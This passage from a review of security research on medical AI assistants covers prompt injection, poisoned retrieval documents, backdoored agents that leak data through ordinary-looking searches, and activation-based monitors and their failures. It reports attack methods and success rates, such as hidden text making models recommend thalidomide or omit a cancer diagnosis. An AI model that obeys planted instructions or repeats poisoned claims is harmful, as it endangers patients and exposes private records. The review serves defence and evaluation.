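or 54%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists an instruction once will often resist it again, but an attacker can vary the wording. *The Framing Gap* (2026) found success rates from 0% to 100% for different wordings of one known type of attack, and trying three of them succeeded about 96% of the time. The same study's averages across ten types of attack were 19.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, 10% for GPT-4o mini and zero for GPT-4o. A model with a low average can still have a wording that works nearly every time, and a test that happens not to include that wording won't find it.

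### Three conditions for exfiltration

A low attack success rate in a test doesn't rule out a successful attack, so operators have to consider what an assistant could do after it obeys a malicious instruction. *The Framing Gap* identifies three conditions that together make exfiltration possible: the assistant has confidential data in its context, reads untrusted text, and can act on the outside world through tools.

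The attack requires an assistant that can access private data, reads text from outsiders and can send data out. An assistant that searches only public guidelines has no private data to send. One that reads patients' records but no text from outsiders never encounters the attacker's instruction. One that reads both but can't send email, open web addresses or contact another system can't get the data to the attacker.

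Each of these is harder to remove in a hospital than it sounds. Hospital records already contain text from outside, and Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, warn that instructions could be embedded in imported clinical notes. It is also easy to overlook ways for data to leave. The backdoored agents sent data out through searches that looked ordinary, and a link in an answer can also carry data. An attacker who is using the assistant can read the data directly in its answer, which is why the extraction tests needed no tools.

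The rule about untrusted text also depends on the model being sound. An agent with a backdoor can cause harm without a planted document, because it learned the harmful behaviour in training. None of this protects people whose personal data has been planted, since an assistant can expose them just by repeating what it finds, without tools or access to private records.

### Limiting what the assistant can read and repeat

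Most hospitals would want an assistant that can see patient records, but they can restrict whose records it sees. With permission-based retrieval, the system stores each document's access rights alongside its text and searches only the documents that the current user may open. The system has to check these rights before the documents reach the model, because instructing a model not to reveal a record it has already read is unreliable. Most of the models in MedPriv-Bench did badly at this.

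Suppose a hospital holds records on 200,000 patients and a ward doctor may open 40 of them. If the assistant has only the doctor's permissions, an outsider's planted instruction that takes it over during the doctor's session can reach those 40 records instead of all 200,000. Permissions limit how much a successful attack can take, but they don't make it less likely to succeed, and they help little if the session belongs to an administrator who can open every record. They also don't block a document planted in a collection that all staff may read.

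Goh and colleagues recommend the same principle for memory and tools. A chatbot for patients should keep each user's conversations separate, and an assistant should have only the permissions its job requires. They base these recommendations on security practice and do not measure how many leaks the controls would prevent or how much they would slow clinicians down.

There are better measurements of data minimisation, which means using and revealing no more personal data than a task needs. Guan and colleagues compared several ways of making medical answers reveal less personal data, and scored the usefulness of the resulting answers from 0 to 5.

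| Model | Protection | Answers with a leak | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | None | 70.2% | 4.89 |
| GPT-5-nano | Privacy instruction | 54.6% | 4.88 |
| GPT-5-nano | Privacy instruction and 100-word limit | 14.8% | 4.53 |
| Med42 8B | None | 85.5% | 3.87 |
| Med42 8B | Privacy instruction | 81.3% | 3.71 |
| Med42 8B | Fine-tuning | 50.5% | 4.25 |
| Med42 8B | Local differential privacy | 31.3% | 3.03 |

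Local differential privacy randomly changes some of the model's word choices so that the output reveals less about the text it draws on. It cut leaks by more than half on Med42, a medical model, but made the answers noticeably worse. Fine-tuning made the answers more useful and less revealing. Part of that gain may come from training on examples from the same benchmark, which would have taught the model which kinds of answers the judge scores highly. A hospital therefore couldn't count on the same improvement with its own records.

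The 100-word limit has the smallest drawbacks of these measures and reduced leaks the most on GPT-5-nano. The automatic judge's weakness with long answers probably doesn't explain this result, because missing leaks in long answers would make the limit look less effective than it was. Cutting the number of retrieved chunks from three to one was a worse trade-off, because it lowered usefulness from 4.88 to 4.30 and reduced leaks only moderately.

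A word limit is reasonable when a model reveals private details by accident, but it would help much less against a planted instruction, since an address or a diagnosis fits easily into 100 words.

### Separating untrusted text from actions

Another approach is to design the system so that a fooled model can do less harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. They share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

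In one pattern, the agent commits to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. For example, when a doctor asks it to send a patient's summary to the patient's GP, it fixes the steps as "read the record, write the summary, email this GP". An instruction hidden in the record then can't add a second recipient, but it could still change what the summary says. The pattern therefore helps prevent exfiltration but still allows false medical advice.

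A stricter pattern uses two models. One plans the work and controls the tools but never reads the untrusted text, while the other reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes results between them under labels, so the first model can have "the address found in the letter" entered in a form without reading the address. A third pattern gives each document to a separate model that may return only a simple answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. A malicious document can then cause its own misclassification, but it can't affect how the system handles the others.

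All of these patterns make agents less flexible. An agent with a fixed plan can't change course when a letter contains something important, even though a doctor would often want it to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this, and think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees. In their case studies, they examine the trade-offs by reasoning about designs.

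Alizadeh and colleagues tested a simple defence related to these patterns in their banking test, by having GPT-4o restrict itself to the tools that a task needed. Attacks then succeeded in 3.1% of cases on the original 16 tasks and close to 0% on the full 48, but the agent completed fewer of the customer's tasks, even when there was no attack. A detector that stopped the agent whenever it spotted an injected instruction also brought the rate close to zero, but made the agent substantially less useful on the larger set. Repeating the customer's request after each step stopped every attack on the 16 tasks but lost most of that protection on the 48, so an operator who had tested only the smaller set might well have chosen it.

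Goh and colleagues want a person to decide on the most serious actions. Their example is a discharge assistant that drafts medication changes and referrals but can't enter them until a clinician approves. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend confirmation for sensitive actions, but they warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe ones. A clinician who approves dozens of harmless requests in a shift may not look closely at the one that sends a record to the wrong address.

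## Experiments on false medical advice

A planted falsehood can do harm even when the model has no access to tools or private records, because the model only has to repeat it to someone who believes it. The retrieval tests on medical questions did not measure how often a model adopts false medical text once it has received it. In experiments that do, researchers usually give the model the false text directly and examine its answer.

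### One document at a time

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave models health questions together with documents of known quality. The questions came from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. The team used 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about general health, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy.

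Human assessors had already sorted real news articles and web pages into helpful ones, which agreed with the medical consensus, and harmful ones, which contradicted it. The team added six kinds of adversarial document designed to outrank reliable pages. Two team members had helped generate these documents with language models for an earlier study. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified each answer by whether it supported the correct position, and GPT-4o mini's classifications mostly matched.

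In the simplest test, a model received a neutrally worded question and one document. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 took the correct side.

| Document supplied | COVID-19 questions | General health questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| Helpful | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| Harmful | 70.3% | 37.7% |
| Adversarial, least damaging kind | 86.0% | 62.9% |
| Adversarial, most damaging kind | 19.2% | 4.4% |

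GPT-4.1 already answered most questions correctly without retrieved documents, so a helpful document could raise its score by only about nine points. A harmful document lowered its score on general health questions by 51 points. On those questions, ordinary web pages with bad advice lowered the score more than two of the six kinds of adversarial document did, so indexing the open web is a risk even without an attack.

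All six models did badly against the most damaging kind of poisoned document. On general health questions, accuracy ranged from 0.4% for Llama 3 8B to 4.4% for GPT-4.1, with GPT-5 at 2.6%. On COVID-19 questions, it ranged from 14.5% for Phi-4 to 31.1% for GPT-5. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that accuracy was higher on COVID-19 because developers trained their models harder against pandemic misinformation. That is plausible, but the difference could also come from the sources, which were news articles for COVID-19 and general web pages for the rest. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

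The published margins of error are probably too narrow because they are calculated as if each of the 229 adversarial documents of a given kind were a separate test, although those documents cover only 27 general health questions.

### When good and bad evidence compete

A real search returns several documents, and Sung and colleagues found that genuine ones often appear alongside planted ones. Amirshahi and colleagues tested such mixtures on GPT-4.1 and concluded that helpful evidence can preserve accuracy. Their figures support this when most of the documents are helpful.

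GPT-4.1 answered 1.7% of general health questions correctly when given only the most damaging document, even if the user's wording leaned towards the right answer. Adding one helpful document raised this to 39% when it came first and 45% when it came second, still well below the 92.5% the model scored with no documents.

The team then supplied ten passages at a time. With eight helpful passages and two bad ones, accuracy on neutrally worded general health questions was 100% for every kind of bad passage. With two helpful passages and eight of the most damaging kind, accuracy on general health questions was about 4%, again with wording that favored the correct answer. The percentages in these tests are consistent with totals of 23 general health questions and 16 on COVID-19, so a single question changes accuracy by four to six percentage points.

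In another test, a reranker selected the ten passages. More than 90% of those it selected were adversarial, and GPT-4.1 answered 13% of the neutral general health questions correctly. But the researchers had added six adversarial documents for every helpful one, so over three-quarters of the collection was adversarial before ranking. An attacker could hardly reach that proportion for a common question about blood pressure. It would be easier for a rare condition with few genuine pages, and easiest for an invented disease like bixonimania, which has none.

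Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, found a similar contrast with newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions and put false claims directly in the prompt, without retrieval. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% on the original questions to 38.0% when the prompt included one false claim in favour of a wrong option. Accuracy was 70.5% when the prompt included a false claim for every wrong option and a true statement for the right one.

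That recovery is less complete than it looks. Even with the true statement in the prompt, models switched 18.7% of their originally correct answers to wrong ones. This is roughly 13 of the 71 percentage points they started with:

71.1 × 0.187 ≈ 13.3

Accuracy stayed level because the true statement corrected about as many wrong answers as there were correct answers that became wrong. The stronger commercial models switched fewer than 10% of their correct answers in this condition, but one of the open models switched 52%. The true statement affirmed the right option directly, which a real guideline seldom does for a patient's question.

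Medical knowledge did not predict how well a model resisted false claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, answered 83.5% of the original questions correctly but abandoned 65% of those answers after reading one false claim. GPT-5.4, at a medium setting, answered 81.3% correctly and abandoned only 36.1% of those answers.

### How the question and the claim are presented

People often ask health questions with an answer already in mind, so Amirshahi and colleagues wrote three versions of each question: a neutral one, one that leaned towards the correct answer and one that leaned away from it. For example, one question is about whether the drug dupilumab treats eczema, which it does. In the version leaning towards the correct answer, the user mentions a doctor's recommendation and asks how the drug works. In the version leaning away from it, the user has heard of the drug but doubts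 it.

With no document, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 92.5% of general health questions worded to favor the right answer and 66.7% of those worded to favor a wrong one. A helpful document nearly closed this gap, raising accuracy on the second group to 93.0%. A harmful document lowered accuracy to 50.9% and 32.6%, respectively. A patient who already believes a false claim and retrieves a page that supports it is therefore the most likely to get a wrong answer. Patients who believe a false claim may also be the most likely to find such a page when they search.

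The paper reports that this order holds across all models and datasets, but its tables contain exceptions. With one kind of adversarial document about COVID-19, GPT-5 was correct 84.0% of the time when the user leaned toward the correct answer and 91.2% when the user leaned toward the wrong one. Against the most damaging documents on general health, accuracy was so low that the user's wording made little difference.

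The apparent source of a false claim also affects whether models accept it. *Mapping the Susceptibility of Large Language Models to Medical Misinformation* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026) found that models accepted false medical claims more readily in text formatted like a hospital note than in the style of a social media post. In MedMisBench, false claims that appeared to come from a medical authority overturned 69.5% of correct answers, compared with 51.5% for all false claims.

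A model is usually right to trust a guideline over an anonymous post. But this preference gives little protection to an assistant that searches a hospital's own files. Everything there looks clinical, so the assistant trusts a planted document as much as a real one.

A model can also be too resistant to retrieved documents, since hospitals use retrieval partly so that it will accept guidelines newer than its training. If a document reports that a diagnostic threshold has changed, the model can't always tell from the text whether the report is false or describes a recent update. A test that counts every changed answer as a failure therefore gives better scores to models that ignore updates.

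MedMisBench may count some reasonable answers as failures. Clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 items and found that the original answer clearly remained correct after the false claim in 84% of cases, which leaves doubt about roughly one in six. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) adds that some questions refer to an X-ray or other image that the benchmark doesn't include. These flaws are too small to explain a fall of 33 points, but they make the exact figure uncertain.

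### How harmful the wrong answers are

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) rated how badly each answer could hurt a patient, whereas an accuracy score counts every wrong answer the same, however dangerous. Its Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark gave 13 open models questions with a poisoned document already among the retrieved text. A judge model, Qwen 2.5 72B, scored each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (catastrophic), where 2 means the answer could mislead and 3 means it could cause serious harm.

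Depending on the model, between 1.6% and 64.1% of answers scored 3 or more, and between 53.1% and 92.2% scored 2 or more. Each model answered 64 of these questions, so one answer accounts for 1.6 percentage points. The table converts some of the published percentages into counts.

| Model | Type | Moderate or worse (of 64) | Severe (of 64) | Counted as severe because the judge's reply was unreadable |
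|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | General | 38 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | General | 34 | 5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General | 38 | 24 | 2 |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical | 36 | 17 | 15 |
| BioMistral 7B | Medical | 38 | 25 | 3 |
| Meditron 70B | Medical | 52 | 34 | 5 |
| Meditron 7B | Medical | 53 | 35 | 0 |
| MMed-Llama 3 8B | Medical | 59 | 41 | 27 |

The two measures diverge because so many answers scored exactly 2, including 37 of the 38 failures for Qwen 2.5 32B. Lee, Jang and Choi explain that these moderate failures more often concern how an answer frames or cites evidence than what treatment it recommends. In one of their examples, a study found that home visits and phone calls helped tuberculosis patients in China keep taking their medicine, but a planted note contradicted this finding and advised relying on directly observed treatment instead. The smallest Qwen model repeated the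 note's advice. Its answer misrepresents the study, but a patient who followed it would still get a standard form of care.

The choice of questions also affects the scores. When the benchmark placed instructions directly in the user's message, 64% to 98.5% of answers scored as severe. However, the researchers used these direct attacks on questions about medication and emergencies. They used the poisoned documents on questions about general information and guidelines, such as how well patients in a study kept to their treatment, where a fatal answer is less likely. The results therefore don't establish that poisoned documents are less dangerous than hostile messages.

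When software couldn't read the judge's reply, the researchers cautiously counted the answer as unsafe. Among the medical models, these unreadable replies (last column of the table) account for 27 of MMed-Llama's 41 severe answers and 15 of MedGemma 27B's 17. Leaving them out gives severe rates of 14 in 37 (38%) for MMed-Llama and 2 in 49 (4%) for MedGemma 27B. Meditron's high rates hardly change.

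Medical training didn't guarantee safety, but these results don't show that it made models less safe. The benchmark didn't compare most of the medical models with the general models they were built from. Meditron also dates from 2023, so its poor result may reflect its age as much as its training.

### How far to trust the judge

Qwen 2.5 72B judged the answers, helped to build the benchmark and was one of the models under test. Two physicians also rated 300 answers and agreed with each other 97% of the time on whether an answer was severely harmful. Their agreement shows that people can apply the scale consistently, but not that Qwen applied it as they did.

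Other judge models gave quite different results, especially for the direct attacks. On the poisoned-document questions, two alternatives agreed with the main judge about severe harm in 75% and 78.5% of cases. On the direct attacks, the main judge found severe harm in 50% to 88% of readable cases, depending on the model that answered, while Mixtral 8x7B found it in at most 2%. Mixtral is an older and weaker model and may have missed the harm. Even so, because changing the judge can move a rate from 60% to zero, the rates are weak evidence of how much patients would be harmed. Comparisons between models under the same judge are more reliable.

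In MedMisBench, a panel of 14 people from seven countries found serious potential harm in 38.2% of the cases it reviewed. This is better evidence that answers from misled models can be dangerous, although the panel assessed text, not what happened to anyone who followed it.

### What simple safeguards changed

Lee, Jang and Choi tried four safeguards, which they describe as diagnostic tools, not as protection fit for a hospital. One told the model to put the developer's instructions above anything in the retrieved text. With this safeguard, Qwen 2.5 72B's severe rate fell from 7.8% to 1.6%, a difference of only four answers (from five to one), while MMed-Llama's count rose from 41 to 46.

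Another safeguard used a small model to clean the retrieved text first. This reduced Meditron 70B's severe answers from 34 to 27 but raised MMed-Llama's from 41 to 48. Adding a filter on the user's question lowered Meditron 70B's count to 24, but the combination also raised the share of harmless questions it wrongly refused from 16% to about 34%. Each model was tested on 64 questions and the totals include unreadable replies, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

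### Newer models on the same questions

Most of the 13 models are now old. In July 2026, the researchers also tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and neither gave a severely harmful answer to any of the 64 poisoned-document questions. GPT-5.5 still gave answers rated moderately harmful or worse to 26 of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 35.

These moderate scores should be read with care because the judge also classified 52 of GPT-5.5's answers and 51 of Gemini's as refusals. For each model, the refusals and moderately harmful answers add up to more than the 64 answers given, so at least 14 of GPT-5.5's answers and 22 of Gemini's must have counted as both. A refusal can mislead a patient, for example by casting doubt on a sound treatment, but few readers would expect a successful attack to include refusals.

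*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested Qwen 3.8 27B, a recent open model, on all 582 of the benchmark's poisoned-document cases. Of its answers, 28.9% scored moderate or worse, compared with 53.1% for the best of the original 13 models. Part of the difference probably comes from a change of judge, because a system built on Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, also had a rate of only 33.3%.

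### Fabricated evidence in the user's message

The highest success rate in this area comes from an experiment that involved no retrieval. Writing in *JAMA Network Open*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. Software secretly added text to the patient's message, as malicious code in a browser might. In the most dangerous scenarios, the added text included fabricated research or guidelines.

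The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations with the added text and in 4 of 108 without it. With the added text, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave unsafe advice every time, and Claude 3 Haiku did in 30 of 36 conversations. After the patient asked about safety, 75 of the 108 conversations still contained the unsafe recommendation.

The 108 conversations covered 12 scenarios, each repeated three times on each of the three models. The scenarios varied widely in danger. In 45 of the 102 successful attacks, the model recommended red ginseng, including for cancer and bowel bleeding, where it could delay proper care. In others, the model recommended opioids for a headache or thalidomide in pregnancy. Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times to recommend thalidomide.

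The team then tried a refined version of the thalidomide attack five times on each of three flagship models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so four times. None of them recommended it without the added text. These models' safety training didn't reliably block even one of the best-known dangers in medicine, though fifteen conversations about one drug can't establish how often such attacks would succeed for medical advice in general.

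The article appears to have swapped its results for two levels of harm. It reports 33 successes in 36 conversations for extremely high harm and 42 in 45 for high harm, but it lists five scenarios in the first group and four in the second, which makes 45 and 36 conversations. Assigning the six failures to their scenarios gives 42 of 45 (93.3%) for extremely high harm and 33 of 36 (91.7%) for high harm. The copy on PubMed Central carries no correction. The article also gives two counts of unsafe answers in the control conversations, four in one place and one in another. Neither error changes the main finding.

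Lee, Jun and colleagues present retrieval systems as another route for such attacks. Their results cover only part of that route, namely how a model treats fabricated evidence after reading it. They don't show that a poisoned document would succeed 94% of the time. Developers train models to follow their users and to be more sceptical of documents, so the same false study might influence a model less in a search result than in a patient's message.

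### Scans and hospital letters

Some medical systems retrieve images as well as text. Given a chest X-ray, they search a collection for similar X-rays and their reports. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted misleading entries that made up less than 1% of such a collection, without knowing which questions users would ask.

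On yes-or-no questions from one set of chest X-rays, GPT-4o was right 67.4% of the time without retrieval, 89.6% with a clean collection and 77.9% in one poisoned set-up. The attack removed about half of the benefit of retrieval, but GPT-4o still did better with the poisoned collection than with none. GPT-4.1, by contrast, did worse with a harmful page about general health than without it. GPT-4.1 had only the harmful page, whereas the X-ray collection still consisted almost entirely of genuine entries.

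On a second set of X-rays, accuracy fell only from 37.8% with a clean collection to 36.8% with a poisoned one. Even with the clean collection, the model scored below the roughly 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions, so this set provides little evidence about the attack.

An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, hid instructions in discharge letters and medical images and had Gemma 3 27B process them. In one task, the hidden text led the model to omit the patient's disease. In the paper's example, the normal summary named a kidney cancer, while the manipulated one offered general reassurance. The manipulated answers in this task contained no false dose or invented study, and the two physicians who assessed them flagged almost none.

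The team also tested a monitor that reads the lists of numbers a language model produces internally as it processes text. One program translated these numbers into ordinary language, and a judge model that never saw the letter searched the translation for signs of an imposed instruction. For one version of the omission attack, the judge identified 49 of 50 manipulated cases from the translation, compared with 2 of 50 from the answer. Using the translations, it also wrongly flagged one of the 50 clean letters.

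The monitor did much worse when the hidden text promoted a particular drug. In one version of that attack, Gemma recommended the drug in all 50 answers, and the judge caught only seven of them from the translation. The same attack on Llama 3.3 70B produced six alarms in 50 cases, as many as the clean letters. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a hospital that rents a commercial model over the internet doesn't normally have.

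### Checking advice against the patient

Several systems for clinical decisions have a team of models discuss each case, in the hope that one will correct another's mistake. Sakib and colleagues tested whether this helps against false text in a patient's record. They added one false passage to each of 591 exam questions, using eight known types of attack, and measured how often a correct answer changed to the attacker's choice. The rate was 28.7% with a single Qwen model and 26.8% with a team of them. With Llama, the rate was higher for the team (60.9%) than for the single model (52.2%). Every model in the team reads the same record, so the false passage can mislead most of them at once.

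Existing defences helped only partly. A warning in the prompt lowered the single Qwen model's rate from 28.7% to 20.1%. PromptArmor, which finds and removes injected text, lowered it to 14.3%. But PromptArmor looks for instructions. The false texts from MedMisBench and the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark mislead the model without instructing it, and PromptArmor flagged none of them.

When their only task was to compare the false text with the patient's symptoms and test results, the same models rejected it in 84% to 89% of the cases where it had misled them. Sakib and colleagues based a defence on this result. A small model first separates the findings in a record, such as a temperature or a blood result, from the judgments, such as a diagnosis or a recommendation. If any judgment supports the system's answer, a larger model checks each one against the findings and general medical knowledge.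 The defence deletes the judgments that fail, and the system answers again.

With this defence, attacks on the exam questions succeeded in 4% to 7% of cases, and accuracy without an attack stayed within half a point of its original level. The defence costs about $2 per 1,000 records. An attacker who could see each answer and rewrite the false text up to five times still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence.

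The defence's main drawback is that it also removes much of the benefit of correct information. The researchers tested this by adding correct notes to the records. On the exam questions, a correct note raised a Qwen team's accuracy from 89% to 98%, and the defence lowered it to 93%. On the hardest set of questions, a correct note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence lowered it to 52%, removing about two-thirds of the benefit. This happens because the checker removes what it can't confirm, and it can confirm least where the model knows least, which is also where a doctor would most want to look something up. Sakib and colleagues suggest giving the checker its own trusted clinical sources, which would then need protection from poisoning too.

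The defence also doesn't check the patient's findings, so it can't detect a false blood result. It has little to check an answer against when someone asks a general question, such as whether zinc helps in pregnancy, because there is no patient record. It reduced the share of a Qwen team's answers rated moderate or worse from 26.5% to 14.1% on the poisoned-document questions from the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark, which mostly concern guidelines and published studies.

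## Studies of how people judge answers that cite sources

False advice can look more trustworthy in an assistant's answer than in the document it came from. Suppose someone has planted a web page falsely claiming that ibuprofen is safe with every blood pressure tablet. A reader who found the page directly might notice clumsy writing or an unfamiliar site. An assistant removes those clues by restating the claim in fluent prose. It adds a working link to the page, perhaps alongside two genuine guidelines that support other parts of the answer, and the reader has no reason to suspect that one of the three references was planted.

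In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) separate three questions that readers can confuse: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the decision the reader has to make. An invented reference fails the first test, and a real study cited for something it never found fails the second. The planted ibuprofen page exists and contains the claim, so it fails only the third test, which is the hardest for a patient to check.

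Peng and Feng also suggest that when checking takes a lot of effort, seeing a citation may lead people to stop there instead of opening it. Their article is a conceptual analysis, and they have not tested the idea.

### Audits of medical citations

How often chatbots invent references depends heavily on the tool and the task. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* gave six tools two prompts each, repeated three times. OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, invented no references, while ChatGPT invented more than 80% of its references. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a test on heart medicine, no tool invented any when asked for up to ten references. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, or 17% of those it gave. Better tools can largely prevent invented references, but this doesn't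 stop them from citing a poisoned document, because that document exists.

According to Peng and Feng, an earlier audit called SourceCheckup found that the sources cited in medical answers did not always fully support them, even when the links were valid and the model used retrieval. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) examined whether sources support the claims in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In September 2026 they submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI collection of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them.

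A classifier compared 12,175 cited statements with the pages they cited and found support for 47.1%. It was stricter than people, however. In a sample of 100 statements, human coders judged 67 to be supported. The published agreement figures imply that the classifier recognised 51 of those 67 and also accepted three of the 33 that the coders rejected. If it made mistakes at the same rates throughout, the true share of supported statements was

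(0.471 − 3/33) ÷ (51/67 − 3/33) ≈ 0.57

This matches the researchers' own corrected estimate of 56.7%. That estimate has a wide margin of error, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction depends on only 100 statements. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the pages it cited gave that instruction. Another 20.8% of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation.

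A much smaller audit covering knee injuries, *Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations*, found better results. Gemini gave 25 citations, 23 of which properly supported its statements, while ChatGPT gave none.

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the physicians' criteria. For 2,065 questions, physicians had named a particular inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews contained one. An overview's score for accuracy and completeness was almost unrelated to how well its statements matched their sources. The correlation was 0.01 overall and 0.06 for short, single questions, which are closer to ordinary searches. Overviews without any citations scored 40.4% on average and those with citations 39.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

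One possible explanation is that the model answers mainly from its training and finds matching pages afterwards. In that case, the links would not show where the answer came from. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes earlier findings that fit this explanation, in which many answers from search-enabled models used no fetched pages, or cited few of the many pages they drew on.

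An audit of support can't detect poisoning. It would count the ibuprofen answer as a success because the cited page does support the sentence. Agnoli and colleagues therefore also scored the pages themselves on six signs of credibility, such as a qualified author, references, dates and disclosure of funding. Pages cited in overviews scored slightly worse than the top five ordinary search results on four of the six. But the credibility scores were almost unrelated to the overviews' accuracy and completeness, with a correlation of 0.10 for one set of criteria and −0.05 for the other.

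### Whether citations raise trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations. Some people saw links relevant to the answer, while others saw links taken at random from other people's questions.

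Citations raised trust, and one citation raised it about as much as five. Trust was lower with random citations than with relevant ones. According to the paper's abstract, even random citations raised trust compared with no citations, but the main text supports this less clearly. It directly compares random citations with none only for answers whose citations the participants had checked, and there the difference was not significant (trust averaged 7.55 with random citations and 7.73 with none).

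Participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. Checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so participants may have read the cited pages even less often. People who checked trusted the answers less, but it isn't clear whether checking reduced their trust or they checked because they already had doubts.

In a larger experiment, invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, some with reference links and some without. Some links were correct and others were invented or broken. The result may differ from Ding and colleagues' because people can see at once that an address is about an unrelated subject, but have to click a plausible address to find out that it leads nowhere. A link to a poisoned document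 would be relevant and would work.

The evidence is weaker for health than these overall results suggest. Links significantly raised trust on only three of Li and Aral's nine questions: jobs lost to AI, civilian oversight of police, and inflation. They had no significant effect on the questions about how often adults need vaccines and about universal healthcare. Each question had less data than the whole experiment, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. The overall effect was larger among people without a college degree.

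*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers and increased their reliance on correct ones. The researchers expected no such benefit from junk sources or broken links. A reader can catch an ordinary error by opening a genuine source and seeing that it doesn't match the answer, but the planted ibuprofen page would confirm the error.

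Outside experiments, people rarely open the sources. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, 58% of whom made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. According to Pew figures quoted in *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*, users clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. These figures cover all kinds of searches, and people may check more carefully when they are worried about their health.

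### Patients and wrong advice

Members of the public have difficulty telling weak medical answers from good ones even when the answers cite no sources. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that doctors had answered on a telemedicine site and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated 44% of GPT-3's answers as low in accuracy.

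In one of three experiments, 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them. They considered 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. When asked to imagine themselves as the patient, they rated their willingness to follow the advice at an average of 3.85 out of 5 for low-accuracy AI answers and 3.68 for doctors' answers, but the difference was not significant.

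The paper's title overstates this evidence. An answer counted as low-accuracy even if three of the four physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it accurate, so some of these answers may have been sound. The doctors' answers were brief forum replies that participants found harder to understand, which could have lowered the ratings those answers received. The experiment shows that people would accept many answers that physicians had doubts about, but not how many people would act on one if they were ill.

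### Doctors and wrong advice

Doctors are better placed than patients to judge medical advice, but they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

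Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error from 8.3 to 19.7. These scores are averages over all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered scores there by about 28 points.

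The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below its level without AI.

The study most relevant to poisoned documents is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), which examined citations directly. In it, 46 physicians answered medical questions first on their own and then with a language model's help. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician's own answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 92% of the time if the model's advice had no supporting citation, and only 35% of the time if it had one.

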